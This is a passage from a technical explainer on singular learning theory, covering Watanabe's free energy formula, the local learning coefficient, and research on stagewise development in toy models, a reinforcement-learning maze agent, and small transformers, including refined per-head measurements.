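where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples and $\varphi$ is the prior. The integral is the region's share of the posterior before normalization, so a lower free energy means a larger share. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 1, its share is $e$ times as large. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions and for large $n$,

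$$F_n(W)=n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1)$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC at $w^*$ and $m$ is its multiplicity.

- $n\,L_n(w^*)$ is the total loss of the region's best weights over all $n$ examples. It grows in proportion to the data.
- $\lambda\log n$ is the price of precision. A setting whose average loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum loses a factor of $e$ or more over $n$ examples, so only the volume within a tolerance of $1/n$ really counts. By the volume law, this is about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and its negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$.
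- $(m-1)\log\log n$ comes from the same volume and grows so slowly that most researchers ignore it.
- $O_p(1)$ stands for everything that stays bounded as $n$ grows, including the contribution of the prior.

In a textbook statistical model with $d$ parameters and a single well-defined optimum, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and the formula gives the usual penalty for extra parameters. In a neural network, $\lambda$ varies from region to region, so the penalty differs between solutions of the same network. The overall size of a region affects only the constant term, so the $\lambda\log n$ term is not a preference for large basins.

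### Two solutions that change places

Suppose a network has two solutions, A and B. B's loss is 0.01 lower per example, but its LLC is 5 higher. If we ignore the smaller terms, B has the lower free energy once $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$.

| Examples | B's saving, $0.01n$ | B's extra cost, $5\log n$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40.0 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
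| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,500 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

Between 3,000 and 5,000 examples, nearly all of the posterior moves from A to B. The switch is abrupt because the odds are exponential in the difference in free energy, not because of anything special in the data or a change in either solution. If the gaps in loss and complexity were both ten times larger, the crossing would come at the same $n$, but all the odds in the table would be raised to the tenth power. This is the best theoretical argument for discrete stages, since it shows how a smooth trade-off between loss and complexity produces a sudden change of solution.

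In general, the crossing occurs where $n/\log n$ equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. It exists only if the solution with the lower loss has the higher LLC, because otherwise that solution would be favored from the start. The constant terms can complicate this when $n$ is small. In the example, a prior that penalized B by a factor of $e^3$ would delay the crossing to about $n = 4{,}500$.

When many solutions are available, the posterior passes through a series of them, each with a lower loss and a higher LLC than the last. This is called the singular learning process. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) show in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that, if the constants don't differ, each switch must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the switch before it. The posterior skips any solution that would break this pattern.

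### From a posterior to a training run

None of this has been proved for gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues call the step from the singular learning process to neural network training an analogy. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, September 2026) still listed the missing connection between the two among the field's open problems.

A high barrier between two solutions can stop gradient descent but does not affect the Bayesian posterior. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, there is a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. A Bayesian transition need not have a corresponding jump in training.

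Hoogland and colleagues apply the idea to transformers more loosely. They expect larger models to change gradually, with brief moments between changes when the posterior would sit stably around one minimum. They look for these moments as plateaus in the LLC curve and call them stage boundaries. In the two small systems described next, the plateaus are long and the jumps between them short, and the researchers call each plateau a phase. A jump between phases therefore corresponds to a short stage in Hoogland and colleagues' terms.

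### Polygons in a toy model

Chen and colleagues studied a network that squeezes six inputs through two hidden numbers and then tries to restore them:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\top}Wx+b\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Exactly one of the six inputs is active in each example. Each input has its own column of $W$, which one can draw as an arrow in the plane. In the notable solutions, these arrows form regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point in evenly spaced directions and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, all six inputs have an arrow.

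The model is simple enough for exact values. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, the 6-gon a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLC rises by 1.5 because the sixth arrow and its bias, three numbers that could vary freely in the 5-gon, now need particular values, and each such number adds 1/2. The arrows of the 6-gon are also longer, so a prior centred on zero counts against it, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two solutions should change places where

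$$0.02055\,n=1.5\log n+2.75$$

which gives $n=601$. (Leaving out the prior's contribution would give about 445, so the constant terms matter at this scale.) Chen and colleagues then sampled the posterior directly, with ten datasets for each value of $n$, and sorted the samples by the number of corners. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon. The loss plateaued at the values calculated for the known polygons and their variants, with sudden drops between plateaus, and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop. About a quarter of 30 runs showed such a rise. Some of the LLC estimates at very degenerate solutions were negative, though they report that the estimates were in the right order.

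The Bayesian prediction succeeded, since sampling confirmed the jump from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about the number of examples the theory had given in advance. The connection to training is weaker. Gradient descent never made that jump. It did jump from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, for which the theory predicts a Bayesian crossing near 380 examples, but Chen and colleagues caution against reading much into their posterior samples below 400. They argue from calculated free energies that most of the jumps seen in training have Bayesian antecedents, though the analysis was inconclusive for two of the eight kinds of jump.

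When the toy model jumps from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, it begins to represent a fifth input and also changes how it encodes the other four. Neighbouring arrows are at right angles and have length 1 in the 4-gon, but are 72 degrees apart and have length 1.17 in the 5-gon. Someone who had recorded the four directions before the jump would have to measure them again. But two dimensions are an extreme case, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a network may be able to add a direction while hardly disturbing the rest.

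### A mouse, some cheese and three policies

Elliott and colleagues, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable, replaces the loss. The proof requires that no possible episode earns more reward than the optimum for its starting position, which holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The formula then keeps its form, with $n$ counting episodes, and the free energies of two policies cross where $n/\log n$ equals the difference in their LLCs divided by the difference in their regrets.

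The test was a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers. In the main experiment the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
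| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

These are averages over 25 training runs. At each transition, the regret fell sharply while the estimated LLC rose. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's policy alone, without using the LLC that was supposed to track them. They could compute the regret exactly because the grid has only 14,520 possible states.

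They had predicted the direction of these changes but not the step at which they would occur. They also chose the main settings so that as many runs as possible would show two transitions. With other settings, the agents sometimes skipped the second phase. This happened when future rewards were discounted less, so that a detour reduced the total reward by less. Skipping fits the rule of diminishing returns, but also other explanations. Even without singular learning theory, one would expect a policy that takes account of the cheese to be more complex than one that ignores it. The result supports the LLC as a measure of complexity more strongly than it supports free energy as the cause of the jumps.

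### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism of the theory is Skalse's 2023 blog post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse mainly disputed the idea that the theory explains why neural networks generalize, meaning why they do well on examples they were not trained on. He argued that the LLC need not match any ordinary notion of simplicity, and offered a model of polynomials in which, he claimed, a needlessly complicated curve has the lowest LLC. Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians behind the toy-model study, was unsure about the example but agreed that such models exist. He replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to represent a function *with a given network*, not how simple the function itself is. He also accepted that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize, and said he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent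 structure. Skalse agreed that it could be useful there.

That exchange doesn't undermine the argument that training proceeds in stages, but it limits what "simple solutions first" can mean. The early solutions are simple in that they have a low LLC, but a person trying to interpret the network may not find them simple.

Skalse also objected that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data. Murfet answered that whether the formula works at realistic values of $n$ is an empirical question, and pointed to the toy model, where it worked at a few hundred examples. He said it was still open whether it works for large language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in high-dimensional networks the errors at finite $n$ could be enormous, and that the formula requires degeneracies to be exact. For example, the loss $w^4+0.0001w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2, because the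 quadratic term dominates very close to the minimum. But it dominates only where the loss is below about $2\times10^{-8}$, a precision that the posterior reaches after some 50 million examples. Until then, this direction behaves almost like $w^4$ alone, with an LLC of 1/4. Errors of this kind had little room to add up in the toy model, which has 18 weights, but a language model has billions.

Skalse thought the mismatch between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was not a serious problem, since gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. Murfet thought the gap was probably larger than Skalse believed.

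Part of that gap arises because $n$ in the formula is the number of examples, while training is measured in steps. Elliott and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of steps by the batch size, which gives the number of episodes that have influenced the weights. This is reasonable when every batch is new, but it cannot explain the jumps in the toy model, where gradient descent reused the same 1,000 examples thousands of times, so $n$ never changed. With 1,000 examples, the formula already favours the 6-gon over the 5-gon by about 1,700 to 1, yet gradient descent was still moving between 4-gons and 5-gons. Something other than new data must have set the timing of the jumps.

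*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested the hypothesis that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the difference in free energy. One test used grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked, and their timing followed the expected trend, but the fit was poor. A test in the toy model of superposition was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how the researcher detected the transitions. The hypothesis comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, but the paper leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

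Chen and colleagues also say they use the word "phase" rather loosely, for a region of weight space around a chosen solution. They count a phase transition whenever two regions swap places in the ranking by free energy, even if a third region holds most of the posterior. In the toy model, for example, gradient descent jumps from the ordinary 5-gon to a variant that gives a constant guess for the input it ignores. By the published values, the Bayesian antecedent of that jump comes at about 1,600 examples, when the 6-gon already has more than 100 million times the posterior weight of the ordinary 5-gon. This transition moves almost none of the posterior, so it is hard to see how it could drive the jump in training.

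### Stages without the LLC

Stepwise learning has other explanations, and some of them deal with gradient descent directly. The most thoroughly solved case is the deep linear network, which also served as a test bed for LLC estimates. Levine sets out the solution by Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli. With two matrices and suitable starting weights, the task splits into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength $s$ in the data. The network's coefficient $a$ for a mode follows

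$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. While $a$ is tiny, its rate of growth is tiny as well, so for a long time almost nothing happens. Then $a$ rises quickly and levels off at $s$. If every coefficient starts at one millionth, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at $t=6.9\tau$ and a mode of strength 0.5 at $13.1\tau$. Between the two rises, the loss is nearly flat.

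Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some directions still lead downhill, so this pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proved that certain two-layer nonlinear networks also learn this way when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. Saddles are a problem for singular learning theory because they are not minima, so the LLC is undefined there. Nobody has yet joined the two theories, even in the solvable case of linear networks. Levine poses the open problem of finding a suitable replacement for the LLC and proving that it rises as the loss falls.

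A third explanation starts from the structure of the data. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, and the bottom level is the text. There are more than $10^{16}$ possible sentences of the longest type alone, too many to memorize.

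The test loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the height of every plateau from the grammar. At an early plateau, the model predicts as well as possible from the previous one or two tokens. At later ones, it also uses hidden symbols higher up in the grammar, which summarize longer stretches of the sentence. The last token is less strongly correlated with distant parts of the sentence than with nearby ones, so a learner needs more data to detect the distant correlations.

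In an analysis that doesn't involve the LLC, Parley also used probes to track the hidden symbols through the layers. Early in training, only the first few layers were useful. Deeper layers became useful later, and eventually the middle of the network encoded the most abstract symbols and the second half turned them into a prediction.

The three explanations disagree about what would happen if a researcher changed the experiment:

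| | Singular learning process | Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Hierarchical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a plateau is | A solution with most of the posterior | The neighbourhood of a saddle | The best loss possible with a given part of the grammar |
| What ends it | More data | Slow growth of a small coefficient | Enough data to detect a weaker correlation |
| Effect of smaller starting weights | None | Longer plateaus | No prediction |
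| What is known in advance | The order of solutions and, with exact values, the critical $n$ | The order and the timing | The order and the height of each plateau |

These explanations may all be partly right. The structure of the data could determine which solutions exist, their degeneracy could determine which of them a Bayesian learner would favour at a given $n$, and the dynamics could determine when gradient descent moves from one to the next. But a loss that falls in steps does not by itself support singular learning theory over the other explanations. Even a rise in the LLC at each step is weak evidence, because a deep linear network also becomes more complex with every mode it learns.

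All of these accounts have more trouble explaining falls in the local learning coefficient (LLC). In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, complexity only increases. Parley's account doesn't involve the LLC, but a model that keeps adding hidden symbols would presumably also become more complex. In the singular learning process, the typical switch raises the LLC. However, Hoogland and colleagues found whole stages in which a transformer's estimated LLC fell, and they describe a full explanation as an open problem. The mouse's network showed a milder, gradual decline in the estimate during the third phase of every run.

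Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy. This explains the direction of the change but not why it happens late. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy at every large $n$, so a Bayesian learner would not normally settle on the more complex one first. Gradient descent might, if it found a complex implementation and then moved gradually towards a simpler one. Elliott and colleagues interpret their result this way. In the third phase, the mouse's behaviour hardly changed, but the way the network's weights represented the policy did. If they are right, a network can reorganize gradually during a performance plateau, and an interpretability researcher would see no jump to indicate that an earlier description may be out of date.

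## The stages found in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of two small transformers into stages using only the estimated LLC, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour that might match those stages. They found five stages in each model. The LLC rises in most of them, as the singular learning process would suggest, but it falls in one stage of the first model and in two stages of the second.

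### The two models

The first is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, much like the models in which Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit. It has 3,355,016 weights, about three quarters of them in the tables that turn its 5,000 possible tokens into vectors and back. It trained for 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each step used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, so the full training run used about 5 billion tokens.

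The second model is much smaller, with 51,717 weights, and does linear regression in context. A training sequence consists of eight pairs $(x_k, y_k)$, where $x_k$ is a list of four random numbers and

$$y_k = t\cdot x_k + \text{noise}$$

The four coefficients in $t$ stay the same within a sequence and change from one sequence to the next. The model receives the earlier pairs and the new $x_k$ and has to predict $y_k$, so it can do well only by inferring $t$ from the context. The loss is the squared error averaged over the eight positions. The model has two layers with four heads each, plus MLP layers, and was trained for 500,000 steps on 256 new sequences per step.

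### Placing the boundaries

The procedure for both models was the same:

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints (mostly every 100 steps for the language model, and 190 checkpoints in all for the regression model). Every estimate reuses the same sequence of random noise, which makes the curve smoother.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
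3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly late in training.
4. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Where the curve flattens without turning, the slope may never quite reach zero, so a boundary also goes wherever its size has a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

Hoogland and colleagues name four choices that affect where the stage boundaries fall: the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether to use the training step or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, a program can place the boundaries without human judgement.

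The number of stages depends on the tolerance. Within a stage the curve only rises or only falls, so the signs of the LLC changes show which boundaries a stricter tolerance could remove. Where a rise meets a fall, the slope has to cross zero, so the boundary is there at any tolerance. Where one rise follows another, or one fall another, the curve only levels off for a while. Four of the eight boundaries inside the two training runs are of this second kind, at 900 and 17,000 steps in the language model and at 1,000 and 126,000 steps in the regression model. A strict enough tolerance would remove them and leave three stages in each model instead of five.

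Producing the curves also takes a lot of compute. Training the language model took about 6 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and estimating the LLC at all its checkpoints took about 200 hours.

### The language model

| Stage | Ends at step | Tokens seen by then | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | +26.4 | Pairs of tokens |
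| LM2 | 6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | +22.5 | Position and common phrases |
| LM3 | 8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | 5.1 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

In LM1 the model learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows another in the training data and measured how far the model's predictions were from those frequencies. By the end of the stage the model came close to the best possible prediction from the current token alone. It could complete "strugg" with "le" and "des" with "ire".

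In LM2 the model starts to use position. The team replaced its positional embeddings (one learned vector for each position in the text) with zeros. Up to the boundary at 900 steps, this barely changed the loss at any position they checked, but after that it raised the loss by a growing amount. The model also got much better, relative to ordinary text of the same length, at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the fragments that make up "Linux" or "Python". Predicting these takes more than the current token.

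The induction circuit forms next. During LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer attend more and more to the previous token. In LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two heads in the second layer rise, and the in-context learning score drops. LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for their small models.

LM3 is the only stage in which the LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, but they leave the question to future work. They report no particular change for LM5.

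### The regression model

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Prediction without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights collapse, worse results on large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
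| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

A model that ignores the context can do no better than predict zero every time, because the coefficients average zero over many sequences. The regression model approaches this strategy in LR1. Its average squared prediction shrinks, reaching a minimum of 0.1 slightly after the stage ends. Hoogland and colleagues compare this to the bigram stage of the language model, since both models first learn the best prediction that needs no earlier context.

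Nearly all of the improvement comes in LR2, when the model learns to estimate the coefficients from the earlier pairs.

During LR3 and LR4 the loss hardly changes, but the model's internals change considerably. Before the model computes its prediction, layer normalization multiplies each of the 64 numbers in the residual stream by its own weight. A large fraction of these weights go to zero, as do many of the weights that turn the result into a prediction, so the prediction ends up depending on only a handful of the 64 numbers. In LR4, layer normalization weights in earlier layers also go to zero, most clearly just before the first attention layer. Training used no weight decay (a penalty that pushes weights towards zero), so the weights must have gone to zero for some other reason.

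The model also gets worse on sequences whose inputs have more than about three times the usual variance, with most of the decline between steps 75,000 and 130,000. It keeps improving on sequences with unusually large coefficients. Testing only on ordinary sequences would not have revealed the decline.

A collapse could lower the LLC because, if one layer stops passing on a dimension, the weights in the next layer that read from that dimension no longer matter. If there are 64 such weights and each used to contribute 1/2, the LLC falls by 32. But this argument requires the collapsed weights to be exactly zero, and they are only small. Hoogland and colleagues don't know how small the weights must be for the argument to hold, or how much of the measured fall the collapse explains.

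### How well the stages match

In the language model, the induction circuit doesn't fit inside a single stage. Its two layers have to communicate, and one can measure this from the weights alone, without running any text through the model. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that determines what a first-layer head writes into the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ the one that determines how a second-layer head matches queries with keys. The K-composition score is

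$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the second head's keys draw on the directions in which the first head writes. For the heads that later become induction heads, it starts to rise near the beginning of LM2, more than 5,000 steps before LM3. At first these heads also compose with other first-layer heads, and those connections weaken later. So the circuit takes shape over three stages, and the boundary at 8,500 steps is roughly where its effect becomes visible, well after it began to form.

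Some changes happen partway through a stage. In the regression model, predictions at later positions stop improving at around 23,000 steps, while predictions at early positions keep improving. This is more than halfway through LR2 and not near a boundary. The embedding, the first set of weights applied to the inputs, begins to lose one of its dimensions near the end of the same stage, where the LLC curve only starts to rise less steeply. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to produce a plateau in the curve, and they do not claim to have listed every change.

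Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model for comparison, and it makes the match look less tidy. Like the two-layer model, it finishes learning bigrams and starts to use position at step 900. But its LLC falls between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 is the second boundary in its curve and the first in the two-layer model's. The same change in behaviour therefore came at the bottom of a dip in the one-layer model and on a plateau between two rises in the two-layer model. This difference, whose cause the researchers did not look into closely, makes it hard to infer from the shape of the curve what kind of change has taken place. They also think the small vocabulary may have made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is rarer when the vocabulary is larger.

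The LLC curve's main attraction is that it requires no prior idea of what the model will learn, but choosing the scores to compare with it does require one. The researchers chose bigrams, n-grams, induction heads and collapsing weights partly because earlier work had pointed to them. With a dozen or more scores and four boundaries per model, some scores would change near a boundary by chance. A stricter test would fix the scores and the size of an acceptable mismatch in advance, and compare the real boundaries with the same number placed at random. The close agreement at 900 steps is impressive, but without such a test the overall match is hard to quantify.

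Training each model five times, with different starting weights and batches, gave firmer evidence for the stages. All five language models had stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into further stages. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. The regression model had the same five stages in every run. This is reassuring about LR5 in particular, because its rise of 3.56 is smaller than the typical difference of 4.2 between estimates made with different sampling noise.

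Simpler measures than the LLC also show some of the regression model's stage boundaries. Those at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are clearly visible in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues also computed the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which revealed only one of the four boundaries. These curvature measures and the LLC rise together early in LR2. At around 20,000 steps the curvature starts to fall while the LLC is still climbing. Both then fall in LR3, until the curvature turns upwards at about 120,000 steps.

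That shows that the two measures differ, but it is evidence against the Hessian only if the LLC boundaries are in the right places. The curvature has a turning point at 20,000 steps, shortly before the model stops improving at later positions, and the LLC curve has no boundary for this real change. The timing may be a coincidence, and one turning point is weak evidence. Still, neither curve can be the standard for judging the other.

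A preprint of the study was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Hoogland and colleagues replaced "Drives" with "and", and the abstract describes the finding as suggestive evidence of a link. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments show only that the LLC and the models' structure change at around the same time. Showing that degeneracy drives development would require altering the degeneracy and finding that the structure changes in response.

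### Transformers that sort lists

A clearer case of a falling LLC comes from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. The paper's main model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLP. It receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and has to sort them. To produce the next number, a head attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it. One head is enough for this, so a model with two has to divide the task between them somehow.

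The model learns to sort within about a hundred steps, while the LLC climbs steeply. For a while afterwards, the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers, and the loss and the LLC stay roughly level. The heads then divide the numbers into separate blocks, and the LLC falls as the loss improves slightly. The model can sort both before and after this reorganization, but what was true during the overlap about which head copies the number 17 may no longer be correct. Without weight decay, the heads still divide the numbers, although less cleanly, and the LLC still falls.

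When the numbers in the lists lie closer together, the model develops further. One head's blocks shrink while the LLC drops to a minimum. The head then switches to copy suppression, lowering the scores of the numbers it attends to. By this point, removing the head has no effect on accuracy and only slightly increases the loss.

The variations on the experiment show how loosely the LLC and the reorganization of heads can be connected:

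| Model | What changes | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | The heads divide the numbers between them | Falls |
| One head | No division is possible, but stripes appear in the copying weights | Falls slightly |
| Three heads | Late in training, the third head turns to copy suppression | No visible change |
| Two heads, numbers up to 200 | Late in training, one head extends its copying to the whole range | No fall |
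| Two heads, training lists with some neighbours swapped | The heads settle into nearly opposite roles | No fall |

The change in the three-head model is the hardest to reconcile with using the LLC to detect changes during training. One head reverses its role at around step 5,900, but the LLC does not respond, and the only tracked measure that changes is the loss on lists with closely spaced numbers. The one-head model presents the opposite problem, since its LLC falls even though there is no second head to share the work.

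The paper places its stage boundaries by eye, using several measures and pictures of the heads' weights. It notes that boundaries placed only at the highs and lows of the curves would have missed the period of overlap. Hoogland and colleagues' definition would make this level period a boundary rather than a stage, even though it has a recognizable structure. The paper also stresses that the models are toy models and that its choice of sampler settings was partly heuristic.

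### What the falls mean for the theory

The singular learning process accounts well for some transitions in which the LLC rises. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained regression transformers on a fixed set of coefficient lists instead of fresh ones for every sequence. With an intermediate number of lists, the model first approaches ridge regression, a general method that works for any coefficients, then specializes in the training lists and gets worse on others. The specialized solution has a lower loss and a higher LLC, so by the theory it should replace the general one only once there is enough data.

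In stages LM3, LR3 and LR4, the loss and the LLC both fall, so there is no amount of data at which the Bayesian posterior would switch from favoring the earlier solution to favoring the later one. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that differences between Bayesian inference and gradient descent may explain these stages.

The estimator could also cause part of the fall, because it gives too low a value where the gradient is not zero. With the settings used for the language model ($n\beta=21.7$ and $\gamma=100$), Cai's formula implies that a gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by about 1.7, slightly more than the whole fall in LM3. This figure is rough because the formula ignores curvature. But LM3 comes just before a bump in the loss, when the gradient may well have been changing. Measuring the gradient at each checkpoint would test this with little compute.

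The falls in the regression model are much larger and correspond to visible changes in the weights, so they are harder to dismiss. The learning rate may have contributed to them. It rose steadily until step 250,000 and then declined, so it was rising throughout LR3 and most of LR4. Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates lead to lower LLC estimates in an image classifier. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether the collapse still happens at the same steps. The language model was trained with a constant learning rate, so a changing rate cannot explain LM3.

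If the falls in the LLC are real, they affect how to interpret two of the boundaries. The theory gives a reason to expect a plateau where the posterior concentrates on one solution until more data favour another. At 6,500 steps in the language model and 40,000 in the regression model, the LLC instead peaks and then falls along with the loss. The theory doesn't explain why learning should pause at these points, so the case for treating them as boundaries depends entirely on the changes researchers found in the models around those steps.

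## Finer measurements of heads, tokens and training data

The LLC of a whole network can stay level while its parts change, because one part may become more constrained as another becomes less constrained. In the list-sorting transformer with three heads, one head reversed its role with no corresponding change in the estimated LLC. When the LLC does change, it does not show which part of the network changed, or for which kind of text. Researchers at Timaeus, the organization behind much of the work on the LLC, have derived finer measurements from the same theory. Some describe a single attention head, and others describe a single token in its context. In 2026 the group also began using these measurements to choose training data that would speed up or prevent the growth of a structure.

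### Restricting the LLC to some weights or some data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, change two things in the definition of the LLC. They split the weights into a group of interest $v$, such as those of one head, and the rest $u$, which stay frozen at their trained values $u^*$. They also choose a distribution of text, which need not be the training distribution. Let $\ell'$ be the average loss on that text, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings $v$ near the trained $v^*$ for which

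$$\left|\ell'(u^*,v)-\ell'(u^*,v^*)\right|<\varepsilon$$

The refined LLC is then

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon/2)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

A head's refined LLC measures how many extra bits are needed to specify the head's weights each time the loss tolerance halves. The weight-refined LLC varies only some of the weights and keeps the training distribution. The data-refined LLC is computed with the loss on different text, and the two restrictions can be combined. SGLD estimates each version by updating only the chosen weights and computing the loss on the chosen text.

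The refined LLCs of a network's parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. The loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$ depends only on the sum of its two weights, so its LLC is 1/2. Freezing either weight leaves an ordinary quadratic in the other, whose LLC is also 1/2, so the two refined LLCs sum to 1. Two heads that could compensate for each other may therefore both look fully constrained when measured separately.

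Changing the text used to measure the loss also reintroduces the problem of slopes, because a model trained on general text is not at a minimum of the loss on computer code, even at the end of training. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the values they report are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the estimates rank the heads correctly.

### Heads that separate into types

Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to the two-layer language model with stages LM1 to LM5. The model has 16 heads. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is head 6 of the second layer. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and one to the current token, and 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. They call the remaining 11 "multigram heads" because removing one mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, common sequences of tokens that may have gaps between them.

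The heads' weight-refined LLC curves start out alike and then diverge. A clustering algorithm given only these curves grouped the heads the same way as the classification by behaviour. In the second layer, heads with a high refined LLC tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads with a low one followed simple rules such as induction or closing a bracket. This fits the idea that the LLC measures complexity. However, each layer has only eight heads, so some of the agreement could be due to chance, and the multigram type is a leftover category for heads that fit no other type.

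On code from GitHub, the refined LLC was lower than on general text for the multigram heads and higher for the induction heads. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because code is full of repeated names and syntax. The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost equal values on general text at the end of training, but on code the value for 1:6 was clearly higher. If the difference was real, 1:6 should matter more for patterns typical of code. When the team removed each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters for 1:6 than for 1:7. A prefix-matching score would not have shown this difference, because it gives both heads the same label.

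### The multigram circuit

The same study found a circuit that nobody had described before. Early in training, the two-layer model behaves like a model without attention and then like a one-layer model, from which it diverges around LM3. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if heads in different layers start to cooperate on complicated multigrams, those heads might lose some of the simple ones they had memorized. To measure this, the researchers used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only simple multigrams.

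Early in training, each head's refined LLC on this text was close to its value on ordinary text, but the two diverged from around LM3. The heads whose LLC on the simple text was furthest below their LLC on ordinary text included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which had developed other functions. They also included the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads mainly handled multigrams throughout training.

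Removing head 0:7 at step 8,500 harms the prediction of one set of multigrams. Removing it at the end of training mainly harms the prediction of closing brackets, which head 1:5 in the second layer also specializes in. A possible explanation is that 0:7 had largely stopped making predictions of its own and begun to supply information to 1:5.

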